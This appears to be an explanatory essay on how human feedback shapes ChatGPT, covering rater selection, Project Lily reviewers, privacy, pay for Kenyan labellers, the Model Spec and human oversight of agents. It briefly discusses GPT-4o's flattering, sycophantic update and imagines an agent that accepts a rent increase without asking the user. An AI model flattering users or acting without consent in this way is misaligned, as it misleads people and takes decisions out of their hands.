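OpenAI announced several changes afterwards:

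- It would treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

In the first report, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users choose between several default personalities. OpenAI published the reports too soon to measure whether these planned changes worked.

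Long-term satisfaction may be a better signal than a rating given seconds after reading an answer, but it can reflect attachment as well as benefit. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that emotional engagement with ChatGPT featured in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release in August 2025. Chatterji and colleagues had classified only about 2% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. People with strong feelings are more likely to post, so the share of complaints exaggerates how common such attachment is.

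Some of those users may well have been getting real help. In the same forum, mental health accounted for 14% of posts about ChatGPT's positive effects before GPT-4o's launch and 41% afterwards. But users who feel better after each conversation and users who are becoming dependent on ChatGPT might both keep returning and say they are satisfied.

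## Who gives the feedback, and what it lets them control

More than a year after OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, contractors were rating ChatGPT's answers partly on whether they flattered the user, according to leaked OpenAI documents reported by the news site 404 Media (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). Users had noticed a fault in a released model, and raters were now checking for it. This is among the best examples for the claim that feedback training keeps people in the loop.

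### What people can express through ratings

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it argued that safety and alignment problems are "complex and subjective" and that simple automatic metrics don't fully capture them. For the final evaluations, it asked raters to reward an answer to the question a user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it badly. Its instructions also said that a reply to an email shouldn't claim that the sender is free next weekend if nobody said so, but that an email to Socrates can make up its context. A person can apply these rules in seconds, though they would be hard to write as a formula.

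People's judgements can also affect answers that nobody rated. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages, even though more than 96% of its training data was in English, but it often replied in English. This generalisation matters because, they note, having people supervise a model on every task would be prohibitively expensive. Developers can also collect new ratings and train again when faults appear. Anthropic did this about once a week in 2022.

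So people's choices do set the target, and they can move it. How much any one person decides is another matter.

### One judgement, from the rater to the user

A screenshot in the InstructGPT paper shows the page where raters ranked answers, in this case summaries of a news article about parrots. The rater has ranked a summary about parrots imitating human speech first and has not yet ranked two others.

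Before the rater began, OpenAI had written the instructions and chosen the prompts, using no more than 200 from any one customer, and a model had written the summaries. The rater could rank the summaries, call some of them equal or skip an unclear task, but couldn't use the ranking to ask for a summary that wasn't among them.

OpenAI fitted the reward model to about 33,000 rankings together. With 40 raters, the average rater would have supplied about 830 of them, or 2.5%. If most raters liked plain summaries, one rater's taste for vivid ones would have had little effect. The raters also didn't know where a given answer would appear.

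The reward model then scored 256,000 new answers without anyone having to read them. Researchers chose how strongly to train on the scores, and OpenAI chose which model to release.

| Step | Who or what decides | What a rater can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the prompts | Customers and raters write them, OpenAI selects | Write some, skip unclear ones |
| Setting the standard | OpenAI | Ask about difficult cases |
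| Ranking the answers | The rater | Rank the answers on the page |
| Generalising from the rankings | The reward model | Nothing |
| Scoring new answers | The reward model, at a strength OpenAI sets | Nothing |
| Releasing the model | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Answering a user | The model, and then the user decides what to do with the answer | Nothing |

Raters as a group strongly influenced the third row and, through it, the rows below it. A single rater had very little influence and could not correct the reward model if it learned the wrong thing from a ranking.

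### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

OpenAI chose its raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. Candidates marked text as sensitive or not and ranked sets of answers, and OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers on both tests. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Selecting for agreement is a reasonable way to check that someone understands the task, but it also tends to exclude people who understand it and have different values.

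The raters were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the respondents and Americans 17%. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and nearly 90% had a university degree. With so few responses, these percentages are only a rough guide to the whole team.

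Raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI's own researchers had agreed with each other at about the same rate in the earlier work on summaries, so carelessness probably isn't the main reason for the disagreements. To save money, OpenAI collected only one person's judgment on most comparisons, so it usually couldn't tell a contested choice from an obvious one.

If every comparison were equally contentious and each rater independently picked the majority's favourite with probability p, two raters would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 0.73 gives p ≈ 0.84, so about one label in six would go against the majority's preference. Much of that would average out over thousands of comparisons, but averaging also hides minority views. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, Ouyang and colleagues say they might want to give more weight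 to the preferences of raters from that group.

In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues name the raters and themselves, rather than humanity. The raters were paid and worked under instructions that the researchers wrote, and the researchers settled difficult cases. Customers also influenced the training through their prompts, and their interests could differ from those of the people using their products. For example, a customer might want users to spend as long as possible on its platform when the users would rather not. The customers weren't a cross-section of the public either, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

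The researchers don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They also think it is impossible to train one system that suits everyone, or whose compromises everyone would endorse. They suggest building models that different groups can adapt to their own values, though they note that these could still affect people outside the group.

A particular set of contractors, researchers and customers made the judgements that shaped InstructGPT. Most of the people who would later use ChatGPT or be affected by it were not among them, so having people in the loop did not give everyone affected a say.

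### Project Lily

By 2026, OpenAI had a much larger workforce giving feedback. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that hundreds of contractors on Project Lily, an internal codename, read real ChatGPT conversations and rated the replies. Other OpenAI projects could involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to another document Cox described.

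According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, a Project Lily reviewer reads a conversation, summarizes what the user was trying to do, then critiques several possible replies and rates each from 1 to 7. Writing the summary makes the reviewer think about the user's purpose before judging the replies. The reviewer also sees a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT. This is probably an improvement on InstructGPT, whose raters had to guess what customers wanted from the prompt alone, though Project Lily's reviewers still have to guess.

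OpenAI sets the standards, which favour restrained, professional language with fewer emojis and less "AI-speak". According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may say it found some information but shouldn't begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". The reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise check whether a reply is true. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams probably check accuracy. If so, these reviewers' ratings could help make ChatGPT less flattering, but they could still give a fluent, subtly false reply a high score.

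OpenAI had kept the team of InstructGPT raters small so researchers could communicate closely with them. With hundreds or thousands of raters, researchers have to rely more on written guidelines. One reviewer said the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted one another. With more raters, the result depends less on any individual's taste, but each rater also has less chance to question the standard.

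Combining many raters' choices also limits the damage that one person can do. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, and doubted that it made much difference. The contractor may be right. If raters would normally prefer one answer 73% of the time, and 5% of them secretly reverse their choices, the observed share falls to 70.7%. The reward model would learn a gap between the two answers about 11% smaller, but it would still rank them correctly. Sabotage could matter more on an unusual topic that few people had rated.

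### Privacy

Reviewers also learn more about the user from the context that helps them judge a reply. The summary of past interactions sometimes indicates where in the world the user may live. Reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifying information, especially in short conversations. In some of the conversations 404 Media examined, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said secret.

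According to International Business Times, the setting that makes conversations eligible for review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off by default for Enterprise, Business and Education accounts. Turning it off doesn't withdraw earlier conversations. The setting gives users some control over whether OpenAI may use their chats, but not over how reviewers judge them.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer until after the story appeared, when it pointed to a help page. Tom's Hardware found that the notice there was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but not where most users were likely to see it. A person who works with the prompts told Cox they didn't think users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

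This disclosure may not be enough under EU law. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an organisation collecting personal data must tell people at the time who will receive it, even if the recipient couldn't identify them. On that reading, hiding usernames from contractors doesn't remove OpenAI's duty to inform users. However, the case didn't involve OpenAI, and the court didn't decide whether a help page would satisfy the duty.

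Other companies also use human reviewers. Google tells Gemini users that people may review some saved chats, and Anthropic says it uses human review for users who have turned on a setting that allows it. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but that some contractors can access such information for projects on personalising its AI.

### Contractors who used AI

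OpenAI's contractors aren't allowed to use AI for this work. Three of them told Cox about the ban, and two said people had lost their jobs for breaking it. One said they saw AI use "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had felt no joy in the job and turned to AI for "a little boost". Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for AI training, said it removes anyone once it confirms that they used AI to complete a task.

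Some contractors check the work of others, and one document gives them instructions for spotting AI use. They may not use detection software, because it is unreliable, and they may not use AI tools such as Grammarly. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not explain their suspicions, since explaining them would help people hide their AI use. Warning signs include repeated words, heavy use of dashes and finishing very quickly. This sounds difficult to do fairly, because an honest contractor can also work fast.

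The effect on ChatGPT is unclear. In the experiments described earlier, AI labels worked about as well as human ones for summaries and everyday requests, but the researchers had chosen the labelling model and measured its biases. Here OpenAI wouldn't know that a model had made a judgement, let alone which model. These accounts show that the person paid for a judgement may not be the one who makes it, but they come from a handful of anonymous people, so they don't establish what share of ratings is affected.

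### Pay, and the workers in Kenya

One Project Lily reviewer reported earning more than $50 an hour for work they described as largely repetitive. About half of the InstructGPT raters chose to answer a survey from OpenAI. None of them disagreed that the pay was fair, and about 79% strongly agreed that they were glad to have done the work.

In January 2023, TIME reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that workers in Kenya had labelled harmful text for OpenAI. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, and earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Kenya in November 2021. Some described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail, according to TIME, as quoted in Business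 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content*.

These workers marked passages as examples of violence, hate speech or sexual abuse, rather than ranking ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI used the labels to train a separate detector, which could block harmful output before it reached a user and help remove such text from training data. The labels influenced what the detector would block, whereas rankings influence what a model tends to write. Unlike RLHF, the detector acts on individual answers while the system is in use, but it does so automatically, so the workers had no part in those decisions either.

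OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, according to the entertainment site LADbible. Sama said it had offered counselling. It ended the work in 2022, earlier than planned. Richard Mathenge, one of the workers, told TIME that they had been "dealing with serious trauma". Labelling text had given them no say in how OpenAI or Sama treated them, so Mathenge and others sought one by other means. In May 2023, he was among 150 African AI workers who voted to form a union of content moderators. That July, he and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate the outsourcing of this work.

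### Written rules and public opinion

If raters mostly apply OpenAI's standards, people outside the company could have more influence by changing those standards. OpenAI publishes many of them in the Model Spec, which it first released in May 2024. The document describes how models should behave, including whose instructions take priority when those of OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. OpenAI said at the time that researchers and trainers working on RLHF would use the document as a guide, and that the company would explore having models learn from it directly.

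The Model Spec lets outsiders compare ChatGPT's behaviour with the rules OpenAI has published. A user who thinks an answer is wrong can check whether the model broke a rule or followed one the user dislikes. This was harder before the rules were published.

But writing a rule doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, and OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update two months later.

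In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, which gathered public input on the Model Spec. More than a thousand people from various countries ranked possible answers to questions that involve value judgements. OpenAI compared their rankings with those the Model Spec implied and found broad agreement. It changed some passages of the Model Spec in response to the disagreements and left others as they were.

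This went further than hiring a more varied group of raters, because participants' views could change the rules. It was still a consultation, in which OpenAI picked the questions, interpreted the disagreements and decided which changes to accept. A thousand people are also a very small sample of ChatGPT's users, and people who take part in such studies may differ from those who don't. The exercise changed the document, but showing that it also changed ChatGPT's behaviour would require comparing the model's answers to the same questions before and after training on the new text.

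### Supervision while a system is running

Even a perfectly representative group of raters would finish its work before a user asked ChatGPT for anything. This timing matters more when ChatGPT can act as an agent, using websites and other software for someone. OpenAI designed its agent to ask the user's permission before actions with real consequences, such as a purchase, and to let the user interrupt it or take over. Unlike a rater, the user can see the specific action and prevent it.

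Suppose an agent handles a tenant's email, and her landlord proposes a higher rent. Raters have generally preferred prompt and agreeable replies, so the agent drafts one accepting the increase. Only the tenant knows she was planning to refuse. If the agent asks her before sending the reply, she can stop it. No number of extra ratings could replace asking her, because the raters couldn't have known about her rent or her plans.

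Good training can still improve this supervision, because feedback can help teach a model which actions are important enough to ask about. A model that wrongly treats the reply to the landlord as routine may send it without asking the tenant. Even when the model does ask, someone who has approved fifty harmless actions may approve the next out of habit, without reading it closely. People who do read closely can still miss mistakes in a convincing answer, as the experiments on raters' errors found.

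European law makes a similar distinction between building a system and overseeing it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Once these rules apply, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

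An ordinary conversation with ChatGPT doesn't usually fall into the high-risk category, but a company could build a high-risk system on the same model. If an employer used such a system to screen job applicants, it couldn't name OpenAI's raters as its human overseers, because they would never have seen the applications and would have no power to reverse a rejection.
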